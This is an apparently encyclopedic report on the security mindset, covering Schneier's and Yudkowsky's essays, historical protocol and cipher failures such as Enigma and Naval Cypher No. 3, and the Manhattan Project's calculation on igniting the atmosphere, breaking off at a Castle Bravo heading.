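# Security mindset and adversarial thinking in high-stakes science and engineering

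## What a security mindset is

A security mindset is the habit of asking what could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety depends on. The term comes from computer security, where programmers have to expect strangers to attack any system connected to the internet. The habit is older than computers. Designers of ciphers, nuclear weapons, submarines and spacecraft have all needed it, usually under other names. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now disagree about how much they need it.

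The best-known definition comes from Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and writer on security. Schneier wrote in *The Security Mindset* (2008) that good engineers think about how to make things work, whereas the security mindset "involves thinking about how things can be made to fail". The essay opens with a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card from the box, and the manufacturer posted the ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone would send ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address someone wrote on the card.

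Several engineers objected to the contrast in the comments under the essay, saying that good engineers already spend much of their time on failure. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly calculate for unintelligent failures, such as a side load beyond a building's limit, a flood that weakens the soil or a lightning strike on a power line. Security people worry about failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan also conceded that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones.

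### Chance, accident and attack

A hospital infusion pump, which drips drugs into a patient, can go wrong in three ways. A part may wear out, which is a reliability problem. A nurse may misread the controls of a working pump, which is a safety problem. Or somebody may tamper with the pump over its radio link, which is a security problem. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson notes in *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), the opening chapter of a textbook, that a typical hospital might own half a dozen makes of pump with different controls, which makes fatal errors more likely.

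Work on one of these problems does not automatically help with the others. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) compares most engineering to programming Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong at random. Designers of secure networks instead program Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment because an adversary controls it. In this report, an adversary is any person, organisation or process that searches for the conditions under which a system fails.

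In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to a stranger's, typed in his own PIN and withdrew the stranger's money. He didn't have to break the encryption, because the designers had not tied the PIN to the account number, a flaw that no random fault would have exploited.

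Roger Needham, Anderson's co-author, had made a mistake of this kind himself. In 1978 he and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, or fixed sequence of messages, with which two people could prove their identities to each other. It has three messages. In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed how a dishonest participant, conventionally called Charlie, could defeat it:

1. Alice opens a conversation with Charlie by sending her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Charlie can read them.
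2. Charlie decrypts the message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Bob concludes that Alice is calling.
3. Bob replies with Alice's number and a random number of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Charlie cannot read this reply, but he can forward it to Alice.
4. Alice takes the reply for Charlie's, decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Charlie.
5. Charlie passes the number to Bob, who accepts it as proof that he is talking to Alice.

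The repair is to put the participants' names inside the messages. Specialists had taken seventeen years to notice that three short messages needed it.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organization he co-founded, uses a calculation to show why ordinary testing misses such things. A program that accepts one kilobyte (8,000 bits) of input at a time has 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, there are far more bad inputs than atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10^2,300 is bad. At a billion random inputs per second, the expected wait for the first failure is about 10^2,291 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Somebody who understands the program can instead start from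 the failure and work backwards to an input that produces it.

The figures are invented and real users do not type at random, but the calculation shows that a long record of trouble-free operation is weak evidence of how a system will fare against a directed search. A more realistic case comes from a reader's comment under Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Some file formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. The chance that the attachment contains the same string by accident is practically nil, so a programmer may not bother to check. Suppose, though, that the program builds its "random" string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter. Anyone who knows those three things can predict the string and plant it in an attachment. The commenter guessed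 that the odds of a match might go from one in 2^192 to one in a hundred or better.

In the MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky focuses on whether something selects for the rare states in which a system misbehaves. He does not think malice is essential, since a process with no intentions can also select for those states.

A designer has to decide which attackers to plan for. A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Anderson and Needham assume an opponent who controls the whole network and can alter any message. They admit that this may look extreme, but point to satellite television, where viewers put a computer between the decoder and its smartcard and changed the messages passing between them. Attacks on such systems cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds. In the threat model for a bank's bookkeeping, the main danger is the bank's own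 staff, according to *What Is Security Engineering?*, and banks dismiss about one per cent of their branch staff every year, mostly for petty dishonesty.

### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. Deep security is harder and means redesigning the system so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions. His example is the file where a computer stores its users' passwords.

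A programmer with ordinary paranoia expects somebody to try to read the password file, and hides it in a protected part of the disk. This works as long as nobody finds a way around the protection. The programmer might next encrypt the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must also be on the machine, and a thief who can reach the file can probably reach the key. The programmer might then hide the key, encrypt it under another key, and hide that one too. Seven hidden keys are not much safer than one, because anyone who can read the disk directly can get all seven the same way.

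The better solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, which don't work as passwords on the login page, so the designer no longer has to assume that the file will stay secret.

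Other assumptions remain, and Yudkowsky advises writing them down. A safety argument is the facts and reasoning from which someone concludes that a system is safe. According to *Security Mindset* (2022), a reference page by abramdemski on the LessWrong forum, a good one has few assumptions, each of them very certain, and ends in a guarantee worth having. The MIRI dialogue replaces the assumption "Nobody can guess the password", which only restates what the designer hopes is true, with two claims that somebody could check: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, so a guesser faces at least 2^50 (about 10^15) equally likely candidates, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, the chance of guessing a given password is below one in a thousand.

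The dialogue justifies the figure of a trillion guesses by assuming that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, which gives some 780 billion guesses. Writing the argument down makes it easy to see that these limits bind only an attacker who guesses through the login page. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on a private machine, and at a billion per second would get through all 2^50 candidates in thirteen days. The designer therefore needs stronger passwords or a hash function that is deliberately slow to compute.

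Extra layers of protection still help when, unlike the seven hidden keys, they fail for different reasons. Defence in depth means arranging several protections so that the failure of one does not cause disaster. Yudkowsky would hash the passwords first, then restrict access to the file in case the hash turns out to be breakable, and then add a salt. A salt is a random value mixed into each password before hashing, so that a thief cannot test one guess against every account at once.

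Cryptographers had adopted a similar rule long before there were password files. Kerckhoffs's principle, named for a nineteenth-century Dutch linguist, holds that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Replacing a key takes moments, but replacing a design may take years, and too many people know the design for anyone to count on its staying secret. Many amateur ciphers fail this test. Beginners keep reinventing one that repeats a password and combines it with the message bit by bit. An enemy who knows the method and can guess a stretch of the message, such as its opening greeting, can recover the password by combining the guess with the ciphertext.

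The distinction between ordinary paranoia and deep security is Yudkowsky's own, as the dialogue acknowledges, and the evidence that they are two separate talents is mostly personal experience. The advice attached to it is better established, since Anderson and Needham had already told designers to be explicit about their starting assumptions and goals. They also warn that making fewer assumptions doesn't mean keeping messages short. In their experience, many faulty protocols came from designers who left out the participants' names to save a little computation, which made the shorter message depend on an extra assumption about who was speaking.

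### Harmless failures

Felten noticed that even Schneier did not claim anything terrible would happen if a stranger received the ants. People with a security mindset still find the possibility irritating. Felten took this interest in "harmless failures", in which an adversary can cause an odd but not directly harmful result, to be another mark of the mindset. An adversary can sometimes combine several harmless failures into a serious one.

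His example is the domain donotreply.com. Companies that did not want replies to their automatic emails often sent them from an invented address at this domain, which they did not own. They presumably thought any replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies. These included delivery failure notices, some with the original email attached, and the attached emails included bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

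The senders could have avoided this in two ways. They could have thought hard about what mail might end up at donotreply.com and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have decided that no mail, whatever its contents, should go to a domain they did not control. The first way works only for people clever enough to foresee the trouble. The second was also easy, because since 1999 an internet standard has reserved names, such as those ending in ".invalid", that nobody can register.

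Yudkowsky argues that an anomaly deserves attention as evidence even when it does no damage, though programmers often have more urgent things to fix. If a program crashes on a strange input, its programmers were wrong about how some part of it behaves, and they do not yet know what else that part might do. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole. The MIRI dialogue credits this policy with making the system extremely robust in general.

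Felten's last piece of advice was not to rely too much on one's own cleverness, because somebody else is cleverer and more motivated. Organisations can act on this by having other people look for weaknesses. A red team is a group assigned to attack its own side's system or plan. Early computer specialists called it a tiger team. There may also be a psychological reason to divide the work. Emmett Shear, a programmer who commented on Schneier's essay, said he could not build things and break things on the same day.

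### Teaching and measuring the habit

Schneier suspected that the mindset is partly innate, and thought it far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. Tadayoshi Kohno's attempt to teach it anyway, in an undergraduate course at the University of Washington, prompted the essay. Kohno's students wrote public security reviews of everyday things such as pill boxes, traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. One student had collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name, and worked out how a thief might do the same. Reviews like this show that students can find weaknesses when a course asks them to, but not that they have a habit of looking for them unprompted.

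*Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking* (Young and Krishnamurthi, 2021) examined written homework from an introductory computing course at Brown University. One question told students to fool a plagiarism detector without changing the meaning of a text, which they did with lookalike characters and logically equivalent sentences. Another asked how someone might abuse the class's own discussion forum. Young and Krishnamurthi judged the students "fairly strong" at adversarial thinking, well before they understood the technology. This is encouraging, but Brown is highly selective. The most important scoring category also gave credit for understanding anybody's goals or experiences, malicious or benign, so a high score need not mean that a student thought like an attacker. There was also little sign that students carried ideas from one assignment to the next. On the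 third and fourth assignments, only one answer in each sample of about 25 referred to earlier homework.

In the other study, *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed twenty computer science students at a British university and asked them to list features for a classroom discussion app. The interviewers did not prompt them to consider security, and the recruitment advertisements had avoided mentioning it. Four students brought up security or privacy, three of the ten who had taken a security course and one of the ten who had not. That difference is far too small to show that the courses helped. One student who had taken a course said that a software engineer should not care about anything outside the specification.

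The two results are compatible. Many students may be able to attack a system when asked, while few think of doing so on their own. But this explanation is a guess, because the students, tasks and scoring all differed.

Adversarial thinking is hard to measure, first because it is poorly defined. Young and Krishnamurthi complain that many authors define it as thinking like a hacker, which is circular if a hacker is someone who thinks adversarially. They also see no evidence that being a hacker is a fixed characteristic of a person. Efforts to build a test have been modest. *Creating a Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (2017) describes 26 interviews in which students reasoned aloud about security scenarios, as groundwork for a standard test. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) sets out a scale from 0 to 3 for marking students' threat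 models, and uses it to compare a class that was taught systems thinking with earlier classes that were not. Švábenský and Cermak (2018), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games*, had undergraduates build games about network attack and defence. The students said they understood the subject deeply as a result, and their peers rated the games highly, but neither is a measure of skill. Unlike exercises set in class, a convincing study would follow trained and untrained people into ordinary design work and count the flaws that each group caught without a prompt.

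Research on working professionals is also thin. For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having one. They identified three connected activities in the interviews, which were monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating whether those flaws matter in a larger context. The last is easy to miss in Schneier's essay, and it partly answers the busy programmer. Because the participants already believed they had the mindset, the interviews cannot show that they find more flaws than their colleagues do. The interviews are better evidence of the habit's drawbacks. Participants mostly spoke well of it, but they also described pressure on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. A reader of Schneier's essay had complained of something similar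 in 2008, saying that people shown a weakness would respond that only a criminal would think like that, and would not fix it.

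## Cipher machines in the Second World War

The Second World War archives of both sides are now open, so historians can compare what a cipher office believed about its ciphers with what the enemy was actually reading. The best-known case is Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used for much of their secret radio traffic. German investigators asked several times whether the Allies had broken it, and each time concluded that nobody could be reading it regularly.

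### How Enigma enciphered a letter

The German manufacturer Arthur Scherbius sold Enigma commercially in the 1920s, and the German navy adopted it in 1926. Enigma had a keyboard and a panel of 26 lamps, one for each letter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through the machine and lit the lamp of a different letter, which became the next letter of the ciphertext.

The current went first to a plugboard, where ten leads swapped ten pairs of letters and left the other six unchanged. It then passed through three rotors, which were discs with 26 contacts on each face and fixed wiring between them, so that current entering at one letter usually left at another. A reflector, with its 26 contacts wired in 13 pairs, sent the current back through the rotors by a different route, then through the plugboard again to a lamp. The right-hand rotor turned one step at every keystroke and the other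 two turned less often, so pressing A three times could light three different lamps. The reflector also meant that if A became K at some setting, K became A at the same setting, so the recipient could decipher a message simply by typing it in.

The designers expected the enemy to capture machines, as Kerckhoffs's principle advises, and relied on the key. Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, a booklet for the US National Security Agency (NSA), works out how many keys there were. In the common army version the count goes as follows:

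- An operator chose three rotors from a set of five and put them in order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities.
- Each rotor could start in any of 26 positions, which gives 26³ = 17,576.
- Ten leads could join the letters in 26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250 ways. The 26! counts every order of the letters. The divisors remove repeats, since the order of the six unplugged letters, the order of the ten pairs and the order within each pair make no difference.

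The product is about 1.6 × 10²⁰. Miller also counts 676 positions of the notches that made the slower rotors turn, for a total of about 10²³. Even with the smaller figure, an enemy testing one key a second would need about five trillion years to try them all, and the Germans changed keys at least daily. Miller quotes a German cryptographer who admitted that no cipher was unsolvable in theory, but judged this one "virtually incapable of solution" if the Germans distributed its keys properly.

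### Why the number misled

The calculation applies to an enemy who tries the keys one by one, which codebreakers avoid if they can. People quickly solve by hand newspaper puzzles that replace each letter of the alphabet with another, even though such a puzzle has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. That is about 2.5 million times the 1.6 × 10²⁰ above.

Enigma's reflector never connected a contact to itself, so the current could not return along the path it had taken, and no letter could be enciphered as itself. This gave codebreakers a shortcut. Suppose a codebreaker guesses that a message contains a particular 20-letter phrase. She writes the phrase under the ciphertext and slides it along, ruling out any position where a letter of the phrase falls under the same letter in the ciphertext. At a wrong position, each letter has roughly a 25 in 26 chance of avoiding such a match, so the phrase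 survives with probability (25/26)²⁰, or about 46%. She can therefore discard more than half of the wrong positions without trying any keys. With a 50-letter phrase, she can discard about 86%.

A second shortcut dealt with the plugboard, which accounted for most of the enormous number of possible settings. Suppose the guessed phrase has W where the ciphertext has R, and four places later has R where the ciphertext has W. The codebreaker picks a rotor setting to test and assumes that the plugboard joins W to A. If the rotors at the first place turn A into K, the plugboard must join R to K. If the rotors at the later place turn K into M, it must also join W to M. But W cannot have two partners, which rules out every plugboard arrangement that joins W to A at that rotor setting. If all 26 possible assumptions about W fail, the rotor setting is wrong whatever the plugboard arrangement. This reduces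 the search to about a million rotor settings (60 × 17,576), which the British could test on electromechanical machines called bombes.

This method needs good guesses, which German habits provided. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of both sides' signals organisations, describes how poor coordination between the German services forced them to send some messages word for word in several keys. Once Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had read one version, it had a near-perfect guess for the others. Weather reports on different networks helped in the same way.

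Captured material helped too. A spy's documents had assisted the Polish mathematicians who first broke Enigma in the 1930s. In May 1941 the British seized a machine from the submarine U-110, and they also took cipher papers from German weather ships. By that September, according to the Naval Submarine League, they could read U-boat messages within 41 hours. German investigators were therefore right to worry about captured keys, but they wrongly assumed that an enemy without the current keys could read nothing.

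### The German inquiries

The first alarm came in 1939, when the German army found decrypted Enigma messages among captured Polish papers. Meyer reconstructs the inquiry from postwar interrogations in *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal history that the NSA declassified in 2007. Codebreakers from the armed forces' high command questioned Polish prisoners, who said they had broken Enigma but gave no details. The investigators also learned that two mathematics students from Posen had been drawing unusually large salaries. They supposed that the Poles had exploited careless operators who sent several messages on the same settings.

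Further study found a real fault. Operators enciphered each message's starting position twice at its head, and in some cases this could reveal the key. The investigators doubted that the Poles had used the fault, because that would have taken either a special machine or a long punched-card operation, but the Poles had built special machines. The Germans changed the procedure in 1940 and raised the number of plugboard leads from six to ten, but did not pursue the matter further.

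After the British sank the battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007), a review of Ratcliff's book. In early September Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that convoys were slipping past his patrol lines and asked the Naval War Staff whether the enemy had the cipher. The staff answered on 19 September that this "does not come into question", but also ordered a full investigation. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) covers the resulting evaluation, which found no problems. The navy nevertheless gave its U-boats a four-rotor Enigma in February 1942, which kept Bletchley Park from reading their messages until December.

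The strongest warning came in August 1943. German military intelligence passed on a report from a source in the US Navy Department that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. Meyer writes that in the same month the German navy noticed that Allied forces had appeared at every one of its rendezvous at sea over several days. The navy's cipher security department ruled out continuous reading. It accepted that the enemy might have taken keys from a sunken submarine, so it introduced a codeword that told officers how to alter their settings. The naval command conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time that year, but only with captured or betrayed keys.

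In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff found the same preferences in the surviving naval investigations, which blamed agents and, above all, Allied radar and location equipment. The investigators' error was understandable, because Allied commanders could act on an Enigma decrypt only if they had a second source as a cover story, such as a radio bearing or an aircraft sighting. The Germans could therefore usually explain Allied actions without concluding that Enigma had been broken.

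In March 1944 the Allies sank a tanker at an Indian Ocean rendezvous without such a cover. After another crisis, the German navy introduced special settings for each U-boat. That year it also told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security, and within a few months he showed that 50 letters of guessed text were enough to break the key. The navy ordered new rotors, but too late to matter. As far as Meyer's and Ratcliff's accounts show, the navy's earlier inquiries had examined how the enemy might have obtained the keys, but the navy had never set a codebreaker to recover one from guessed text.

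The army had come closer to doing this. *The War Diary of Inspectorate 7/VI* (2017), a blog post on army signals records, dates the department set up to examine German ciphers to 1941. Meyer reports that by 1944 army analysts had used elaborate machinery to find a general method of attack for certain compromised cases, and had called the navy's Enigma procedures "totally inadequate".

Meyer and Ratcliff disagree about how confident the Germans were in Enigma. Ratcliff describes a stubborn belief in the machine that survived the war. Meyer thinks historians have relied too heavily on what senior officers told their interrogators. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50 per cent secure and banned the sending of operational orders by radio. An improved rotor with adjustable notches was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision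 because they still considered Enigma secure. The air force also introduced an improved reflector that operators could rewire, but used it incorrectly. Meyer makes a good case that many Germans had doubts, but most of them suspected traitors, and the armed forces kept the machine to the end.

### Naval Cypher No. 3

While Bletchley Park was reading Enigma, the German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which British and American escorts used for Atlantic convoys. This cipher used a code book rather than a machine. A clerk looked up each word or phrase, found its four-figure group, and combined the group with random figures from a printed table of 15,000 groups. Another set of figures showed the recipient where in the table to begin.

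If two messages used the same stretch of table, a codebreaker could subtract one from the other. The random figures cancelled, leaving only the difference between two groups from the code book. The cipher was therefore safe only while each table carried little traffic, and traffic soared after the United States entered the war. At times in 1942 the Germans read up to 80% of the messages they intercepted, according to the Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945). They sometimes learned of convoy movements 10 to 20 hours in advance. From February to June 1943 they could also read the Admiralty's signal about U-boat positions nearly every day, and work out from it which way the convoys would turn to avoid the U-boats.

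Here the officials responsible did suspect the cipher. In 1941 the Admiralty told the fleet that its high-grade codes were no longer unbreakable, even when users followed the rules. By April 1943 it assumed that the enemy had recovered many groups from the code book. But a replacement had to be printed and carried to ships all over the world. The Admiralty issued new tables every fortnight and then every ten days. It also asked the US Navy to move its escorts to other British ciphers, but the Americans refused. The Admiralty replaced the book on 10 June 1943.

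Suspicion did not always lead to the right repair, either. In January 1941 the Admiralty began to disguise the figures that gave the starting point in its main naval cipher. The Germans could read nothing for four weeks, and after that barely a tenth of what they had read before. In September the Admiralty switched to a scheme it thought was stronger, and the Germans soon recovered. It brought the disguise back in December 1942, this time for Naval Cypher No. 3 as well. Clerks added to the trouble by choosing starting points near the front of the table or the top of a page, despite repeated warnings. The Admiralty learned only after the war how much the September 1941 change had helped the Germans.

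The naval staff were reviewing their own ciphers, so they may have overstated how early they had worried. But their list of German successes is unflattering and comes from captured records and interrogations. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *The Enigma Traitors* describes another British lapse. When the army in North Africa needed improved models of Typex, the main British cipher machine, dozens turned out to be at Bletchley Park, where the codebreakers were using them.

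### SIGABA

Experience in codebreaking shaped the design of the American machine that the Army called SIGABA. In the 1920s William Friedman, later the US Army's chief codebreaker, had solved messages from an early American rotor machine by exploiting the regular movement of its rotors. Frank Rowlett, a codebreaker on his staff, proposed using additional rotors to control the movement of the ones that enciphered the message. In the finished machine, which the Navy built, five rotors enciphered the text and ten others determined which of the five would step. An enemy could no longer assume that one rotor moved at every letter and its neighbour at every twenty-sixth.

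*SIGABA/ECM* (NSA, 2021) describes SIGABA as the only machine system of the war that no enemy broke at all. That record is weaker evidence of its security than it looks, because the Germans believed that SIGABA was unbreakable and put little effort into attacking it, as the Times Higher Education review notes. According to another NSA account, American cryptographers worried that details of how it worked would leak, or that foreign codebreakers would collect enough traffic to break it, and the Army and Navy began work on other machines. The Allies also had special teams that attacked their own side's ciphers and looked for operators' mistakes.

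### Rival offices, makers and breakers

Rivalry between German cipher offices is well documented, but the Americans had similar quarrels, so rivalry alone cannot explain why one country replaced its machine and the other did not. In 1939 a German army officer named Kempe held the captured Polish papers. He was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, a senior codebreaker at the high command, and told him only that the papers showed Enigma had been broken. Fenner never saw them. According to Meyer, the German navy apparently knew nothing of the Polish affair, and the high command did not hear of the 1943 warning from Washington because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted the sharing of secrets. In the United States, a declassified NSA history records a Navy order that kept the Army's Signal Corps from learning about an earlier Navy machine. The Navy did not revoke the order until January 1940.

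Fenner had also helped to develop Enigma's plugboard, and even after the war he would not accept that the Poles had broken the machine. Both facts are on record, but it is a guess, though a natural one, that the first caused the second. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby suggests more generally that people who believed in Enigma would have looked for evidence that it was secure. This too is an inference, based on what psychologists know about other people.

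In the German navy, at least, the people who made ciphers and the people who broke them formally belonged to the same organization. OP-20-G's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume III*, a US Navy intelligence report, places the German intercept service inside the naval communications division. Yet Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the B-Dienst, still insisted in 1970 that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. He argued that his own service would have noticed it in the British messages it was reading. Having codebreakers was evidently not enough if nobody assigned them to attack their own side's machine.

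The Germans captured several British Typex machines without their rotors and worked out from letter statistics that Typex resembled Enigma. They decided that an attack would need far more staff than they had and largely left it alone. After the war, Meyer writes, German codebreakers excused their failure against Typex on the grounds that Enigma was unreadable. A serious attempt on Typex might have shown them that Enigma could be broken.

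## The Manhattan Project and the first thermonuclear tests, 1942 to 1954

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. The US Army was about to take over the work as the Manhattan Project, which designed its bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. According to the traditional account, as reported in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group quickly settled that question and spent the rest of its time on a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb would use the heat of an atomic bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, to fuse light ones. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air.

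Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the first fusions heated the neighbouring air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. In Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they also discussed the hydrogen in sea water. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found a reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe told this story in a 1991 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and recalled that Teller was soon convinced, as was Oppenheimer when he got back.

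### Energy gained and energy lost

Emil Konopinski, who had been at Berkeley, later did a fuller calculation at Los Alamos. He, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote it up in a classified report, LA-602, in 1946, the year after the first bomb test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe its central idea as a comparison of two rates. The fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues decided to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. The calculation runs as follows:

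1. Assume that two nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, which gives a target area of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Assume also that every fusion releases 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts), the energy from the reaction that makes magnesium and helium.
2. Physicists also express very high temperatures in MeV, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, and each cubic centimetre of air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ of them. Multiply the density, target area, speed and energy, then halve the result because each fusion takes two nuclei. The gain is about 1.3 MeV per nucleus every microsecond.
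3. The hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them. An electron that swerves past a nucleus emits X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
4. Divide the loss by the gain. LA-602 calls this ratio the safety factor. While it stays above one, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out.

The safety factor was above one at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. The report called this "disquieting", and 1.6 does seem a thin margin against igniting the atmosphere.

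The better protection was that no bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV. In a small fireball, the fast particles from fusion escape before they can heat the air that has to burn next. The report put the smallest dangerous fireball at about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV takes roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ joules, the energy of nearly two million bombs like the first one. Wiescher and Langanke write that real explosions heat the air only to a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei are very unlikely to fuse. In a much larger fireball, escaping X-rays would also take energy from hot electrons, which would cool the air faster. Konopinski and his colleagues also considered steam above the oceans, which would add hydrogen to the air, and found that the hydrogen's reactions could not add much.

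Even so, the report's conclusion was less confident than Bethe's later statements. It allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee did the missing experiments in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the measurements.

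### Who saw the calculation

Teller, who had raised the danger, also signed LA-602, the report that dismissed it, which counts in the report's favour. The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* finds the episode admirable for a project racing in wartime, and says it would have been worse than irresponsible not to check. But the people who checked belonged to one small circle. Konopinski had once held a fellowship under Bethe's supervision. The government kept LA-602 secret until 1979. According to Bethe, Compton never saw either calculation, although Oppenheimer had taken the problem to him as his superior.

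Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the matter before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. On the night of the test, he worried that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, was displeased at first, but *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) quotes him as later deciding that the joke had calmed people.

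Compton gave a different account in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives this version, while Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, about nine times smaller. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a figure, since LA-602 contains no probability and no results that could be used to derive one. When he asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

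Bethe had earlier said that Buck misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks she probably reported him correctly, because Compton never corrected her. If Kent is right, Compton was willing to accept a risk that the physicists who had done the work did not think existed. Nobody outside the project had any say in whether that risk was acceptable. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

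### When the argument itself is wrong

Bethe was certain because he trusted the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that such arguments have a serious flaw one time in a thousand, and that disaster follows in one of every thousand flawed cases. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all the danger lies in the possibility of a mistake.

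The one-in-a-thousand figure for flaws is at the low end of a range cited by Ord and his colleagues. They cite an estimate that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to believe that any human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

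One objection is that a mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower. That is correct for ordinary risks, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping the pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so. This answer does not apply to Teller's question, which came with a plausible mechanism.

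The best defence of the Trinity decision is that the safety margin was enormous. If Konopinski had overestimated the energy needed by a factor of a thousand, the bomb would still have been more than a thousand times too weak. The missing measurements also mattered little, because he had assumed the worst value he could justify. For most of the errors one can imagine, P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is therefore much smaller than one in a thousand. A large margin gives much less protection against a process that the model omits, which was the subject of the report's own caveat. For such cases Ord and his colleagues recommend a second, independent argument and a red team assigned to show that the danger is real. Teller informally played the red team's role in the Berkeley group, at least until Bethe convinced him.

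### Castle Bravo

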